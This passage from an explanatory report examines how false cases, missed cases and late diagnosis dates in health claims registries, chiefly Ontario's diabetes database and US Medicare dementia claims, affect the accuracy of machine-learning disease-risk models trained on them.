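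A survey provides stronger evidence. *Self-reported diabetes is associated with self-management behaviour* reports on 32,848 Ontario respondents to a national health survey in 2000 and 2001 whose survey records were linked to the registry. Of these, 1,812 were on the registry, and 1,356 of those said that they had diabetes, while the other 456 did not. Even if all 456 were false cases, the specificity among respondents would be above 98%. A specificity of 97.1% would mean at least 800 false cases, so several hundred people without diabetes would have had to tell the interviewer that they had it. Some may have done so, perhaps after a doctor mentioned borderline results. The registry was also younger then than in 2005 and had had less time to collect errors.

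Mistakes in the 2018 reference standard probably also made the standard rule's specificity look too low. The automated chart search found only 90.9% of the diabetes cases identified by manual chart review, so it would have missed about 1,550 people with diabetes in the 2018 sample. If the standard rule identified these people as often as it identifies others with diabetes, about 1,400 of its 3,250 apparent false positives would be real cases, and its true specificity would be about 98.6% rather than 97.6%. The correction would be smaller if doctors who barely documented a patient's diabetes also rarely billed for it.

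Specificities between 97.6% and 98.5% would mean that the 2005 list contained roughly 127,000 to 206,000 false cases, or 15 to 25% of its entries. That range seems more likely than the original estimate of 249,840. A published rebuttal of that estimate is hard to find, and Lipscombe and colleagues repeated it in 2018 as a reason to prefer stricter rules. Manuel and colleagues had themselves recommended testing such calculations with a range of error rates. They also proposed that registries give each person a probability of having the disease instead of a yes or no, so that models could be trained on the uncertainty.

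### An estimate from German insurance totals

Researchers can also estimate how common false cases are without reviewing charts. Brinks, Tönnies and Hoyer (2022) did so for type 2 diabetes in *Importance of diagnostic accuracy in big data*, using claims data on about 70 million people with statutory health insurance in Germany.

The share of people of a given age who have diabetes rises with new cases and falls because people with diabetes die at a higher rate than others. A differential equation relates this prevalence to incidence and death rates. If the claims contain errors, the change in recorded prevalence between 2009 and 2015 will not match the recorded incidence and the death rates. The researchers solved for the false-positive rate that removes the mismatch. They did not know the sensitivity, so they drew 100,000 values between 50% and 99.9%, and the estimated false-positive rate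 hardly depended on which value they used.

An estimated 217,000 people had a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, with a 95% interval of 204,000 to 229,000. About 172,000 were women and 40,000 were men. These figures are medians of separate simulations, so they don't add up exactly. Among women without diabetes, the false-positive rate peaked at about 12 per 1,000 between ages 60 and 70, while among men without diabetes it stayed below about 6 per 1,000 at every age.

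The narrow interval reflects only uncertainty about sensitivity. The assumption that sensitivity and specificity are the same for prevalent and incident cases is a bigger source of uncertainty. A woman without diabetes who has a diabetes code for five years counts as a false prevalent case each year but as a false new case only once, so the two error rates probably differ. The death rates of people with and without diabetes also came from claims, and the researchers did not correct them for false diagnoses.

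The false cases amount to 3.7% of the 5.8 million Germans with a recorded diagnosis in 2009, far below any plausible figure for Ontario. Much of the gap may come from differences in the case definitions. In the German data, people counted as prevalent cases only if they had two confirmed diagnoses within the year, whereas the Ontario database keeps everyone who ever qualified. When Lipscombe and colleagues required two claims in the latest year alone, only 2.6% of the people listed were false cases, but the rule missed 41.5% of the true ones. German coding also separates suspected from confirmed diagnoses, and under national law, coding a suspected disease as confirmed is fraud.

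Brinks and colleagues suggest that women have more false diagnoses because they see doctors more often. This would be the kind of feature-dependent error that can reverse a model's ranking. The Ontario evidence is mixed. In the survey of 2000 and 2001, 73% of the women on the registry said they had diabetes, compared with 77% of the men. The lower figure for women could mean that more of them were false cases, but it could equally mean that fewer of them knew of their diagnosis or chose to mention it. Lipscombe and colleagues found no difference by sex in how well the rules performed.

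### Dementia in US Medicare claims

Diabetes is among the easier diseases to find in claims. *Ascertainment of chronic diseases using population health data* compared claims-based definitions with the survey answers of 85,549 people in Ontario. It used kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.80 for diabetes and high blood pressure, and between 0.29 and 0.36 for stroke, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

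Dementia is even harder to identify from claims, because it develops slowly and many people who have it are never diagnosed. In the United States, researchers often use claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers nearly all older adults. In *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026) compared Medicare claims with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that includes memory and thinking tests. They used the survey data to predict which of 7,901 people aged 65 and over had dementia, then checked whether each person's Medicare records from 2016 to 2018 contained at least one claim with a likely dementia code.

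The claims identified 50% of the people with dementia, with a specificity of 97%. Per 100 people, they found 6 true cases, missed 6 and wrongly listed 2.7, so the PPV was about 69%. Unlike in diabetes, missed cases outnumbered false ones by more than two to one. Adding weaker evidence, such as a code for mild cognitive impairment or a prescription for a dementia drug, raised sensitivity only to 59% and lowered specificity to 93%.

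The errors were systematic. People whose dementia the claims missed were younger and healthier than those whose dementia was recorded. People who had trouble with everyday tasks such as dressing or managing money were less likely to be missed if they had dementia, but more likely to be wrongly listed if they did not. Women with dementia were more likely to be missed than men. Sensitivity ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in the East South Central states. A model trained on these labels would learn part of this pattern, so it would overpredict dementia in frail people and underpredict it in fitter ones.

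Sensitivity differed less by insurance type. It was 52% in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, and 46% in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the plans. Different rates of dementia are unlikely to explain this gap. *Performance of Claims-based Dementia Algorithms* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2025) used another national survey and found probable dementia in 8.1 to 8.5% of people in traditional Medicare and 8.2 to 9.1% of those in Medicare Advantage.

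Claims did better in an older, much-used comparison with the Aging, Demographics, and Memory Study, in which clinicians assessed 856 older Americans in person. *Assessment of Rural-Urban Differences in Health Care Use and Survival* reports that Medicare's standard dementia flag, which requires one claim in three years, had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 89% against the clinicians' diagnoses. For Alzheimer's disease alone, *Adolescent Cognitive Aptitudes and Later-in-Life Alzheimer Disease and Related Disorders* reports a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95%. Because dementia affects about 12% of the people covered, a specificity of 89% would make nearly half of the flagged people false cases.

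The two studies used different code lists and periods, which accounts for some of the gap between 85% and 50%. Their reference standards also differed. Gianattasio and colleagues had no clinical examinations and relied on a prediction formula that other researchers had developed on those same 856 people. Under the strictest version of the claims rule, the formula gave an average dementia probability of 0.62 to the people the claims missed and 0.82 to those the claims identified. Some of the people the claims missed may therefore not have had dementia, and the true sensitivity could be higher than 50%.

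In *Sensitivity of Nursing Home Cost Comparisons to Method of Dementia Diagnosis Ascertainment*, an expert panel found dementia in 48% of a group of nursing-home residents, while Medicare claims showed it in 39% and the residents' charts in 37%. Checking the claims against charts alone would therefore have missed much of the undercount. *Derivation and validation of an algorithm to predict transitions* reports that an Ontario rule for identifying dementia had a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 99.1% against electronic charts. That check measures how well claims reproduce doctors' diagnoses, but it provides little information about the many people with dementia whom no doctor has diagnosed.

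Payment also affects which diagnosis codes appear in claims. *Using U.S. Medicare records to evaluate the indirect health effects on spouses* reports that providers once had considerable trouble getting Medicare to pay for dementia care, and cites evidence that they tended to bill for patients' physical illnesses instead.

### Doctors whose pay does not depend on claims

Doctors paid a salary or by capitation (a fixed sum per patient) earn the same whether or not they file a claim. Canadian provinces often ask these doctors to file claims anyway, as a record of their services (shadow billing), but the doctors have little reason to file every claim or choose diagnosis codes carefully. According to *Mining rich health data from Canadian physician claims*, physicians on alternative payment plans submitted about half as many claims on average as physicians paid a fee for each service, and they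 used fewer distinct diagnosis codes. If Helen's family doctor were on a salary and filed a claim for only one of her two visits, the registry would miss her case even though she had received the same care.

In *Estimating the completeness of physician billing claims for diabetes case ascertainment*, Ellison, Gao and colleagues (2023) identified 86,110 people in seven provinces who filled a first prescription for a diabetes drug between April 2014 and March 2016. They checked whether each person met the standard claims rule for diabetes within two years before or after that prescription. The rule missed 14.8% of people whose prescriber was paid only by fee-for-service and 12.2% of the rest.

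The overall figures do not show how the rule performs without shadow billing. In Newfoundland and Labrador, where physicians do not shadow bill, the rule missed 6.9% of the patients of fee-for-service doctors and 36.8% of the patients of other doctors. In Nova Scotia the figures were 3.8% and 4.8%. In Ontario the rule missed more patients of fee-for-service doctors (16.9%) than of other doctors (10.5%), but only about 5% of the Ontario patients had a fee-for-service prescriber. The study also classed doctors as non-fee-for-service if any part of their income came from another source, so many doctors in that group still had a reason to bill.

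Prescriptions are an imperfect reference standard. Some people take diabetes drugs for other conditions, and the prescriber may not be the doctor who sees the patient regularly. People who manage their diabetes through diet and exercise alone are left out of the comparison, and claims probably miss them most often. Earlier research supports this. *Social determinants and spatio-temporal variation of Ischemic Heart Disease in Manitoba* cites a 2009 study by Alshammari and Hux in which diabetes records from shadow-billing physicians under-represented milder cases. However, *Association of Specialist Physician Payment Model With Visit Frequency, Quality, and Costs* cites a comparison with medical records in Alberta that found shadow claims about as accurate as paid ones.

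Missing claims affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. If a salaried doctor rarely files claims, the doctor's patients appear to make few visits and rarely develop diabetes. A model trained on their records can therefore associate few recorded visits with low diabetes risk.

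## Checks of recorded diagnosis dates

Chart reviews usually check whether the people in a registry have the disease, not when they were diagnosed, so a patient whose recorded diagnosis date is three years late still counts as a true positive. Late dates are a problem for prediction models because the inputs can then include months of treatment for the disease the model is supposed to predict.

A recorded diagnosis date can be late for three reasons. The disease may exist for years before a doctor diagnoses it, the doctor may not enter a code for it until well after the diagnosis, and more time may pass between the first code and the record that satisfies the case definition. Measuring each delay requires a different kind of evidence, and a registry can have a short delay at one stage and a long one at another.

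### From onset to diagnosis

Patient records don't show the day type 2 diabetes begins, so researchers estimate it by testing people at intervals. Makam, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying patients with diabetes and the earliest date of diagnosis*, cite an American study of middle-aged adults in which the median delay from onset to a doctor's diagnosis was 2.4 years, even with an effective screening program. More than 7% of the new cases went undiagnosed for at least 7.5 years. *Association of prior outpatient diabetes screening with cardiovascular events and mortality* reports that people with undiagnosed diabetes in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, received a clinical diagnosis after a median of 2.2 years. The 2.2 years presumably start at the cohort's own blood test, when these people had already had diabetes for an unknown period.

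The delay also depends on how often a person sees a doctor. In the Ontario survey data that Wilson and colleagues analyzed, 85% of men with more than six family doctor visits in the previous year had a glucose test within five years, compared with 51% of men with no visits. Visit frequency can therefore predict errors in the recorded diagnosis date as well as errors in disease status.

For diseases that make people ill quickly, the delay is far shorter. Miller, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive framework to estimate the frequency, duration, and risk factors*, used US insurance claims to count visits for related symptoms before a diagnosis, and treated any excess over the earlier trend as missed chances to diagnose. Between 7 and 8% of stroke patients and 16 to 21% of heart attack patients had at least one missed chance, and the delay averaged about a week for both. For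 tuberculosis, the share was 64 to 82% and the average delay was 34 to 45 days. This method can only detect delays that begin with a visit to a doctor, so it would miss the years when diabetes has no symptoms.

For a model meant to predict a physician's diagnosis, only the delays after diagnosis are label errors.

### From diagnosis to the recorded date

Makam and colleagues tested the date of a patient's second diabetes code as the date of diagnosis. They used electronic health records from a public hospital system in Dallas, so the codes came from patient encounters rather than claims. For comparison, they built an algorithm that gave points for different kinds of evidence, such as 0.75 for a diabetes code and 0.5 for a fasting glucose in the diabetic range, and dated the diagnosis to the day the total reached 1. Physicians then reviewed the charts of 341 patients with and without diabetes.

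The second code matched the physician's date exactly in 4.6% of cases, while the points did so in 76% (the paper's abstract gives 78.4%). Another 27% of cases had no second code during the study.

The 4.6% rate of exact matches is less serious than it sounds, because if a doctor enters the first code on the day of diagnosis, the second normally comes at a later visit and its date can almost never match exactly. The share of dates that were badly late matters more. Makam and colleagues put this at 11% of cases for the second code, apparently using the three-month margin they allowed elsewhere. That would leave about 62% of cases with a date within three months. The points were more than three months late in only 2.6% of cases.

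The missing second codes are harder to interpret. Everyone in the study joined the hospital system between January 2009 and April 2011, and those who joined near the end had little time to receive two codes. With longer follow-up, some of them would have been given a late diagnosis date instead of being missed. *Optimal strategy to identify incidence of diagnostic of diabetes using administrative data* cites a Manitoba estimate that 96% of people with diabetes have another medical contact for it within two years, which suggests that the two-claim rule eventually identifies most patients.

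The second code was much more accurate in young people. Lenoir, Wagenknecht and colleagues (2021), in *Determining diagnosis date of diabetes using structured electronic health record (EHR) data*, studied 3,777 probable cases under the age of 20 at three US children's hospitals. The second code gave the right calendar year of diagnosis for 86.5% of them. A rule that took the earliest sign of diabetes (a code, a high blood glucose or HbA1c result, or a diabetes drug) was right for 85.9%. The second code's wrong dates were often too late.

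The errors in these figures include 107 young people who turned out not to have diabetes and 119 who were diagnosed before the hospitals' usable electronic records began in 2009. Without those two groups, the second code gave the right year in 92% of cases.

The disease explains the contrast with Dallas better than the looser target does (a calendar year instead of an exact day). The looser target explains little, because the second code was also within one month of the true month in 85.1% of the young people. About 91% of them had type 1 diabetes, which usually comes on quickly and needs insulin, so a child returns to the clinic soon after the diagnosis and receives the second code there. Many of the Dallas patients were uninsured adults, whose care is more likely to have gaps.

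Lenoir and colleagues also found that using more kinds of evidence doesn't always make the diagnosis date more accurate. In the 277 young people with type 2 diabetes, the earliest-sign rule gave the right date in 80.9% of cases, and the date of the second code was right in 86.6%. A single high glucose result can precede the diagnosis by some time. The earliest-sign rule uses the date of that result, whereas the Dallas algorithm required further evidence.

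Neither study isolates the delay between a diagnosis and its first code, which requires knowing what doctors wrote at the time. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the clinical notes from before each patient's first code for type 2 diabetes for an explicit diagnosis. Both datasets were electronic health records. At a private US hospital, the notes did not match the coded date for 585 of 2,302 patients, or about 25%. In MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, they did not match for 2,298 of 5,207, or 44%.

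The language model seems to have classified the notes accurately. Every excluded note that the researchers reviewed contained a current or earlier diagnosis, and one of the 150 retained notes they reviewed should have been excluded. However, they did not run the check on patients without a diabetes code, so people with diagnosed but uncoded diabetes may remain in the comparison group.

The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The same numbers of diabetes patients, 585 and 2,298, left the datasets at this step. At the private hospital, these patients had no notes left after the researchers deleted everything from the first mention of diabetes onwards. A patient with even one note before the first mention stayed in, with a corrected date, so the true share of late codes at that hospital could be higher than 25%.

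The short histories in MIMIC-IV raise its figure. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, 84.5% of its patient records consist of a single visit, and even the patients in their final dataset had only 2.3 notes on average. If a patient has only one note before the first code and that note mentions diabetes, no usable note remains. The note may also describe diabetes that another doctor diagnosed years earlier, before the patient came to this hospital. Part of the 44% is therefore likely to be old diabetes in patients new to the hospital, not slow coding. The step that removed the 2,298 patients also included manual cleaning and matching with controls, which may have removed a few more.

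An even larger group could not be checked for late codes because their records had no notes from before the first code. This group included about 73% of the private hospital's diabetes patients and 58% of those in MIMIC-IV.

### Old cases that look new

Claims have the same weakness when the lookback period is short. Suppose a man has had diabetes since 1995 but has no diabetes claims for three years before he sees his doctor about it in 2002. A two-year lookback would count him as a new case in 2002, making his recorded diagnosis date seven years late. A five-year lookback would include his earlier claims and exclude him from the new cases.

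The Quebec study of the two-claim rule shows how common this is. It counted adults who met the rule in 2002 and had no diabetes record of any kind in the lookback period. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a similar count for 2020 in *Optimal Look-Back Period to Identify True Incident Cases of Diabetes*, using insurance data from the Chinese city of Weifang, where only four years of earlier records were available.

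| Lookback | New cases, Quebec | New cases, Weifang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91,872 | 23,288 |
| 2 years | 52,508 | 21,472 |
| 3 years | 43,473 | 20,468 |
| 4 years | 39,595 | 19,806 |
| 5 years | 37,473 | – |
| 10 years | 33,498 | – |

With a one-year lookback, 64% of the cases counted as new in Quebec were existing cases, judged against a ten-year lookback. The share fell to 36% with two years and 11% with five. Compared with a four-year lookback, a one-year lookback overcounted new cases by 132% in Quebec but by only 17.6% in Weifang. Weifang's diabetes outpatients averaged eight or nine diabetes claims a year, so few of them could go a whole year without one and be miscounted as new. The two studies also used different case definitions, which may account for some of the gap.

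Even ten years of records are not enough to determine which patients are newly diagnosed. The Quebec researchers' ten-year count was 33,498 when they excluded anyone with an earlier diabetes code, and 38,342 when they excluded only people who had already met the full two-claim rule. The additional 4,844 people had earlier codes that never satisfied the rule. Some had probably had diabetes for years, and others may have had a stray code years before they developed it. The researchers had no charts to tell them apart.

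Medicare claims show the same pattern over shorter periods. Griffiths, O'Malley and colleagues (2013), in *Misclassification of incident conditions using claims data*, followed 33,731 women with breast cancer and counted conditions that first appeared in the three months after the cancer diagnosis. When they cut the lookback from 36 months to 6, apparently new diabetes rose from 34 to 76 per 1,000 women and apparently new heart failure from 20 to 36. More than half of the diabetes cases that looked new with six months of records had therefore appeared in earlier claims.

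In the comparison group of 101,649 women without cancer, with the full 36 months of lookback, new diabetes appeared in 3.4 per 1,000 over three months, a tenth of the rate in the women with cancer. Breast cancer is unlikely to cause that much diabetes in three months. More probably, the tests and visits that follow a cancer diagnosis brought existing diabetes into the claims, in which case its recorded date reflects when the cancer was diagnosed.

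A longer search can introduce new errors. Metwally, Soppe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of observability period on the classification of COPD diagnosis timing*, searched the Medicare claims of 185,405 people with lung cancer for pre-existing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). As the lookback grew from one year to five, the share with pre-existing COPD rose from 36% to 51%. Among patients with five full years of coverage, searching one year of claims found 70% of the cases that searching five years found. The researchers assumed that none of the additional cases were false, but they accepted a single diagnosis code as evidence of COPD, a rule for which they cite a specificity of 78.4%. Some of the increase could therefore come from incorrect codes that accumulated over the longer search.

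A longer lookback also changes who is in the data, at least where people switch insurers. Epping, Geyer and Tetzlaff (2020), in *The effects of different lookback periods on the sociodemographic structure*, used claims from a German insurer with about 2.1 million members aged 25 and over. Requiring five years of continuous membership removed 21% of them. The loss was between 32 and 43% in the age groups under 45 but no more than 3% among those aged 75 and over. As a result, the crude rates of new heart attacks and strokes rose with a longer lookback, although excluding old cases that had been counted as new should have lowered them. The losses also differed by income and occupational qualification. A model trained on the remaining members would learn from people who are older and switch insurers less often than the population it is meant for.

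Epping and colleagues report that rates of new cancer cases in German claims came close to those in the cancer registry only with seven years of lookback. However, agreement between totals is weak evidence that individual patients are classified correctly. *The impact of the lookback period and definition of confirmatory events*, another study of German cancer claims, points out that equal numbers of false and missed cases would produce the same agreement. Data protection rules prevented its researchers from linking the claims to the registry to check for such errors.

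Inoue, Agatsuma and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a claims-based algorithm to identify incidents*, checked Japanese hospital claims for gastric cancer against medical records and found that the length of the lookback hardly mattered. The PPV was 89.7% with one year of lookback and 90.1% with three, and the two extra years removed two of 194 people from the list. Their rule required a treatment specific to gastric cancer, such as surgery or chemotherapy, in addition to a diagnosis code, and patients usually start such treatment soon after diagnosis. Few of the false positives were old cases. Of the 38 in the full development sample, two were recurrent cancers and 20 were benign tumors that doctors had treated in the same way. Because the rule requires treatment, it cannot find patients who never receive any.

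Most of these differences are explained by how quickly a disease forces a diagnosis, which determines how late the recorded date is likely to be, and how regularly it produces coded records afterwards, which determines how much lookback is necessary. Type 2 diabetes tends to be diagnosed late, but it then produces records fairly regularly because patients need repeated prescriptions and checks. Osteoarthritis also tends to be diagnosed late, and it produces records less regularly. Nanditha, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of lookback windows on the prevalence and incidence*, compared lookback periods of up to 16 years for eight diseases in British Columbia, in people with HIV and a matched group without it. Three years of records were enough to identify at least 80% of existing diabetes cases, but osteoarthritis and liver disease needed nine. The researchers note that people often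 manage osteoarthritis with over-the-counter painkillers and physiotherapy, neither of which appears in the province's claims.

Researchers also disagree about how much remaining error is acceptable, so they recommend different lookbacks for diabetes. Yang and colleagues recommend two years and the Quebec study recommends five. A Western Australian study that Yang and colleagues cite arrived at 13 years, partly because it used a much stricter cut-off.

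The Ontario Diabetes Database is less likely to record an old case as new than its two-year minimum suggests. It keeps everyone it has ever listed, and its records begin in 1991, so a person who first qualified in 2013 had up to 22 years of earlier claims in which an old case could have been detected. Old cases recorded as new should be most common among entries from the early 1990s and among people who had recently moved to the province.

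### An 18-month delay in a model's inputs

A long lookback does not correct a diagnosis date that is late because doctors were slow to code the disease. Ontario's laboratory database gives some idea of how often the registry's dates are later than the blood tests. *Association of prior outpatient diabetes screening with cardiovascular events and mortality* linked this database to 178,753 people whom the registry listed as new cases between 2014 and 2016. The researchers took each person's latest outpatient test from the three years before the recorded date, excluding the final 90 days. That result was already in the diabetic range for 59,855 people (33%).

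One such result does not establish diabetes, because diagnosing a patient without symptoms requires two on different days. The linkage also does not show whether the doctor overlooked the result, was waiting to repeat the test, or had diagnosed diabetes without coding it. But the reason makes little difference to a model that uses laboratory results as inputs. A 90-day buffer would exclude none of these results, and a one-year buffer would exclude only some.

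Suppose Helen's doctor diagnoses diabetes on 16 December 2013, as before, but codes only her high blood pressure. The first claim with a diabetes code comes 18 months later, and a second follows in September. The registry records the date of the earlier claim as her diagnosis date. The model has a two-year observation window and a one-year buffer.

| Date | Event | Place in the model's data |
|---|---|---|
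| 16 June 2012 | – | Observation window opens |
| 18 November 2013 | Fasting glucose of 7.4 | Input |
| 9 December 2013 | Fasting glucose of 7.6 | Input |
| 16 December 2013 | Clinical diagnosis, coded as high blood pressure | Input |
| March 2014 | HbA1c test to monitor her treatment | Input |
| 16 June 2014 | – | Observation window closes, buffer begins |
| 16 June 2015 | First claim with a diabetes code | Recorded diagnosis date |
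| September 2015 | Second claim with a diabetes code | Helen meets the case definition |

The inputs contain the two fasting results above 7.0 from which the doctor diagnosed Helen's diabetes. A model can easily learn that people with such results nearly always enter the registry. Its evaluation would then count Helen's diabetes as predicted a year ahead, although she had already known about it for six months when the window closed. With the correct diagnosis date, the window would have closed on 16 December 2012, before either test.

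Even an 18-month buffer would be too short, because the window would close on the day of the clinical diagnosis, after both glucose results. A 19-month buffer would close it on 16 November 2013, two days before the first test. Researchers who have laboratory results could instead exclude anyone with two diabetic-range results before the window closes, which would remove Helen whatever her recorded diagnosis date. That check depends on doctors having ordered the tests, so it works least well for people who rarely see a doctor.

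## Risk models trained on the Ontario Diabetes Database

The best-documented machine-learning models built on the Ontario Diabetes Database come from a group at the University of Toronto and the company Layer 6 AI. In 2019 Ravaut and colleagues published a model that predicts diabetes onset, and in 2021 the group published another onset model and a model that predicts diabetes complications. All three use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each model uses different information from the registry, so a false case or a late diagnosis date affects each one differently.

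| Model | People | Observation window, buffer | What the registry supplies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset, 2019 | 146,371 adults, 53.3% of them cases | 5 years, 1 year | Who is a case, and the date from which the windows count back | 0.803 |
| Onset, 2021 | 2,137,343 people of all ages | 2 years, 5 years | The quarter labeled "yes" | 0.803 |
| Complications, 2021 | 1,567,636 people ever listed | 2 years, 3 years | Who is in the study | 0.777 (average of five complications) |

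### The 2019 model

For the 2019 model, the researchers drew a random 10% sample of the registry and kept adults with a recorded diagnosis date between 2008 and 2017. As controls, they added a similar number of people outside the registry with the same mix of ages and sexes. They trained the model on people with dates up to 2015 and tested it on those with dates in 2016 and 2017.

More than half of these people are cases, so the model's PPV of 75.7% doesn't apply outside the study. In a population where 1% of people developed diabetes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 3%. The AUC doesn't depend on the share of cases. The formula for how random label errors lower the AUC also still applies, because oversampling cases doesn't change the share of false cases among listed people or the share of missed cases among unlisted people.

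Two features of the sample are more troublesome. Controls had to be alive at the time of the study, but the paper mentions no such condition for cases. A man who had heart failure in 2010 and died in 2013 could therefore be a case but never a control, and the model may have learned to associate serious illness with future diabetes. The data for the test years also look incomplete. The study has about 8,400 cases a year from 2008 to 2015 but only 5,300 a year in 2016 and 2017. Diabetes is very unlikely to have become that much rarer, so the records probably stopped partway through 2017. If so, the most recent cases are people who met the case definition quickly, which favors those who see doctors often.

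The inputs included the number of records each person had per year in each dataset, so the model could use visit frequency directly. Blood tests contributed most to its predictions. Laboratory data alone gave an AUC of 0.726 and physician claims alone gave 0.698, compared with 0.799 for all the data in the same version of the model. With a one-year buffer, some of those test results may date from after the clinical diagnosis, which would be leakage. But the AUC stayed above 0.70 for predictions up to six years ahead, and few recorded diagnosis dates could be late enough to cause leakage over that interval. Leakage could explain part of the drop from 0.80 to 0.70, but not why the model predicts better than chance.

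### The excluded 4.1%

Before training, Ravaut and colleagues checked whether each person's records were consistent with the registry's rule for setting the diagnosis date. The paper's supplementary materials list the properties they checked. In the diabetes cohort, 4.1% of people failed the check. The researchers excluded these people, remarking that healthcare labels are not perfect. They also excluded controls who failed the same check but did not report how many.

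It seems odd that a control could fail, since someone not in the registry has no diagnosis date. Perhaps the researchers applied the rule to the claims themselves and dropped anyone whose result disagreed with the registry. For example, a woman with two diabetes claims during a pregnancy might fail this check if it ignored the registry's exception for gestational diabetes.

The paper's main text reports no result with the excluded people included, but their possible effect on the test score has limits. Because the AUC averages over cases, the AUC for all cases is a weighted average as long as the model and the controls stay the same:

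AUC for all cases = 0.959 × 0.803 + 0.041 × AUC for the excluded cases

| How the model would rank the excluded cases | Their AUC | AUC for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Below every control | 0 | 0.770 |
| At chance | 0.5 | 0.791 |
| As well as the other cases | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Above every control | 1 | 0.811 |

It is reasonable to guess that the model would rank excluded people who never had diabetes no better than chance. Excluded people who did have diabetes, but whose recorded date was too late, would probably rank high because their inputs would contain signs of treatment. A mixture of the two groups would leave the AUC close to the published figure.

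However, the 4.1% used in this calculation describes the diabetes cohort before the researchers limited it to adults diagnosed in certain years, so the share among the test cases could be different. The calculation also ignores the excluded controls. If they too made up 4.1% of their group, the limits would widen to about 0.74 and 0.82. The lower half of that range would be most relevant if many of these controls had diabetes claims, because the model would rank them high and its score would fall.

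The bound also does not cover errors in the training data. If the 4.1% applies there as well, about 2,900 cases are missing from that data. Random errors on that scale would barely change how the model ranks people, but errors concentrated in one kind of patient could bias how it ranks those patients. The size of that bias cannot be estimated from the published AUC, which measures only the model trained without the missing cases.

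The exclusion also leaves most label errors in place. A false case with two stray diabetes claims satisfies the rule, so it stays in. The rough conversion from the chart studies puts the share of false new entries between one in eight and nearly one in three, far more than 4.1%. A health system using the model could not apply the same exclusion, because checking the cases requires records that do not yet exist when the model makes its prediction.

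### Predicting onset five years ahead

The 2021 onset model came closer to real use. Ravaut and colleagues designed it for planning prevention programs, not for caring for individual patients. They sampled the whole population and kept new cases at the same rate as in the registry. The test set had 1,967 new cases among 236,506 people during 2016, or 0.2% per quarter.

The 2021 AUC was 0.8026, almost the same as in 2019, but the tasks were very different. In 2019 the cases and controls had the same mix of ages, so age alone did little to distinguish them. The 2021 sample included children, who rarely develop diabetes. People under 20 made up 24% of the test examples but only 2% of the cases. If the model ranked almost every case above the people under 20, its AUC among adults would be about 0.74.

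The paper gives a range of 0.8021 to 0.8029 around the AUC. This range probably shows how much the AUC varied when the researchers retrained the model, as a similar range does in their complications paper. With 1,967 cases, the sampling error is about 0.012 in either direction by a standard formula, which is many times wider than the reported range. The University of Toronto's *Researchers use AI to predict risk of developing type 2 diabetes* described the model as "about 80 per cent accurate", which confuses AUC with accuracy. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be 99.8% accurate in any quarter.

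If the label errors were random, the AUC formula could be reversed to estimate how well the model predicts true diabetes. A measured AUC of 0.80 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.85 if one in eight new cases were false, and to 0.93 if 30% were false.

The 2021 model's AUC of 0.93 for predictions five years ahead is hard to believe for a model without data on body weight. The Diabetes Population Risk Tool, an older Ontario model, uses body mass index, smoking, ethnicity and other answers from a health survey. *Predictive Modelling of Diabetes Risk in Population Groups* reports that the tool's updated version had a C-statistic of 0.77 when predicting entries in a diabetes registry. The comparison is loose because the two models cover different ages and periods, but it suggests either that the share of false cases is closer to one in eight or that the 2021 model can predict some of the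 errors, which would raise its measured AUC.

The five-year buffer seems to have kept most diagnosed diabetes out of the inputs. Among people with a test result, future cases had a mean HbA1c of 5.92%, compared with 5.63% for everyone else. Both means are below the 6.5% threshold for diagnosing diabetes, but some people could already have been above it, and only 23.4% of patients had any laboratory value.

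### People with no later contact

The researchers started with about 2.55 million people and excluded 416,151. The largest excluded group, 191,999 people or 7.5% of the starting population, had their last contact with the health system before the earliest target window in their part of the data. Another 120,539 already had a diabetes diagnosis, and 103,613 were immigrants who arrived after their observation window ended.

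Population registers keep some people who have died or moved away, so a rule like this has a sensible purpose. Kenaszchuk and colleagues describe prevalence figures that leave out anyone without contact for ten years for this reason. The rule in the onset study appears to be much stricter, at least for the test set. The test windows began in January 2016 and the study's records ended that December. The rule would therefore remove a healthy man who saw his doctor in December 2015 and next needed one in 2017, even though he had lived in Ontario throughout.

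The same man would have stayed in the training set, whose windows began in 2013. This difference may help explain why the exclusions removed 21% of the people set aside for testing but 15% of those set aside for training.

The 191,999 people whom the rule removed would all be labelled "no" in the registry, because anyone with a recorded diagnosis date has had a contact. If the test set lost the average 7.5%, about 22,500 people, putting them back would lower the recorded yearly incidence from 0.83% to 0.76%. A model calibrated without them would then overstate the full group's recorded risk by almost a tenth.

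Including the excluded people would probably raise the AUC, to at most 0.82, since people who seldom see a doctor are likely to get low predictions. The exclusion therefore probably did not inflate the published AUC. It removed the people whose negative labels are least reliable, because nobody could have diagnosed them during the target window. Their labels are correct if the model predicts physician-diagnosed diabetes and they still lived in Ontario, but if it predicts diabetes itself, testing it against a better source would be most informative for this group. Health planners would also have to score these people, since nobody knows five years in advance who will stop seeing a doctor.

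### Too many predicted cases among frequent users

Ravaut and colleagues compared predicted with recorded risk by sex, age, immigration status, neighborhood characteristics and number of contacts with the health system. The two agreed well, except that the model predicted slightly too many cases among people with many contacts and too many among the 5% with the highest predicted risk.

The model may have overfitted to chance patterns among heavy users. Feature-dependent label error is an unlikely cause of the result because the training and test labels come from the same rule. If heavy users collect more false codes, the model learns a higher risk for them, and the test labels contain the same excess. A fall in diagnoses does not explain the result either, because recorded incidence rose from 0.19% per quarter in the training years to 0.21% in the test year.

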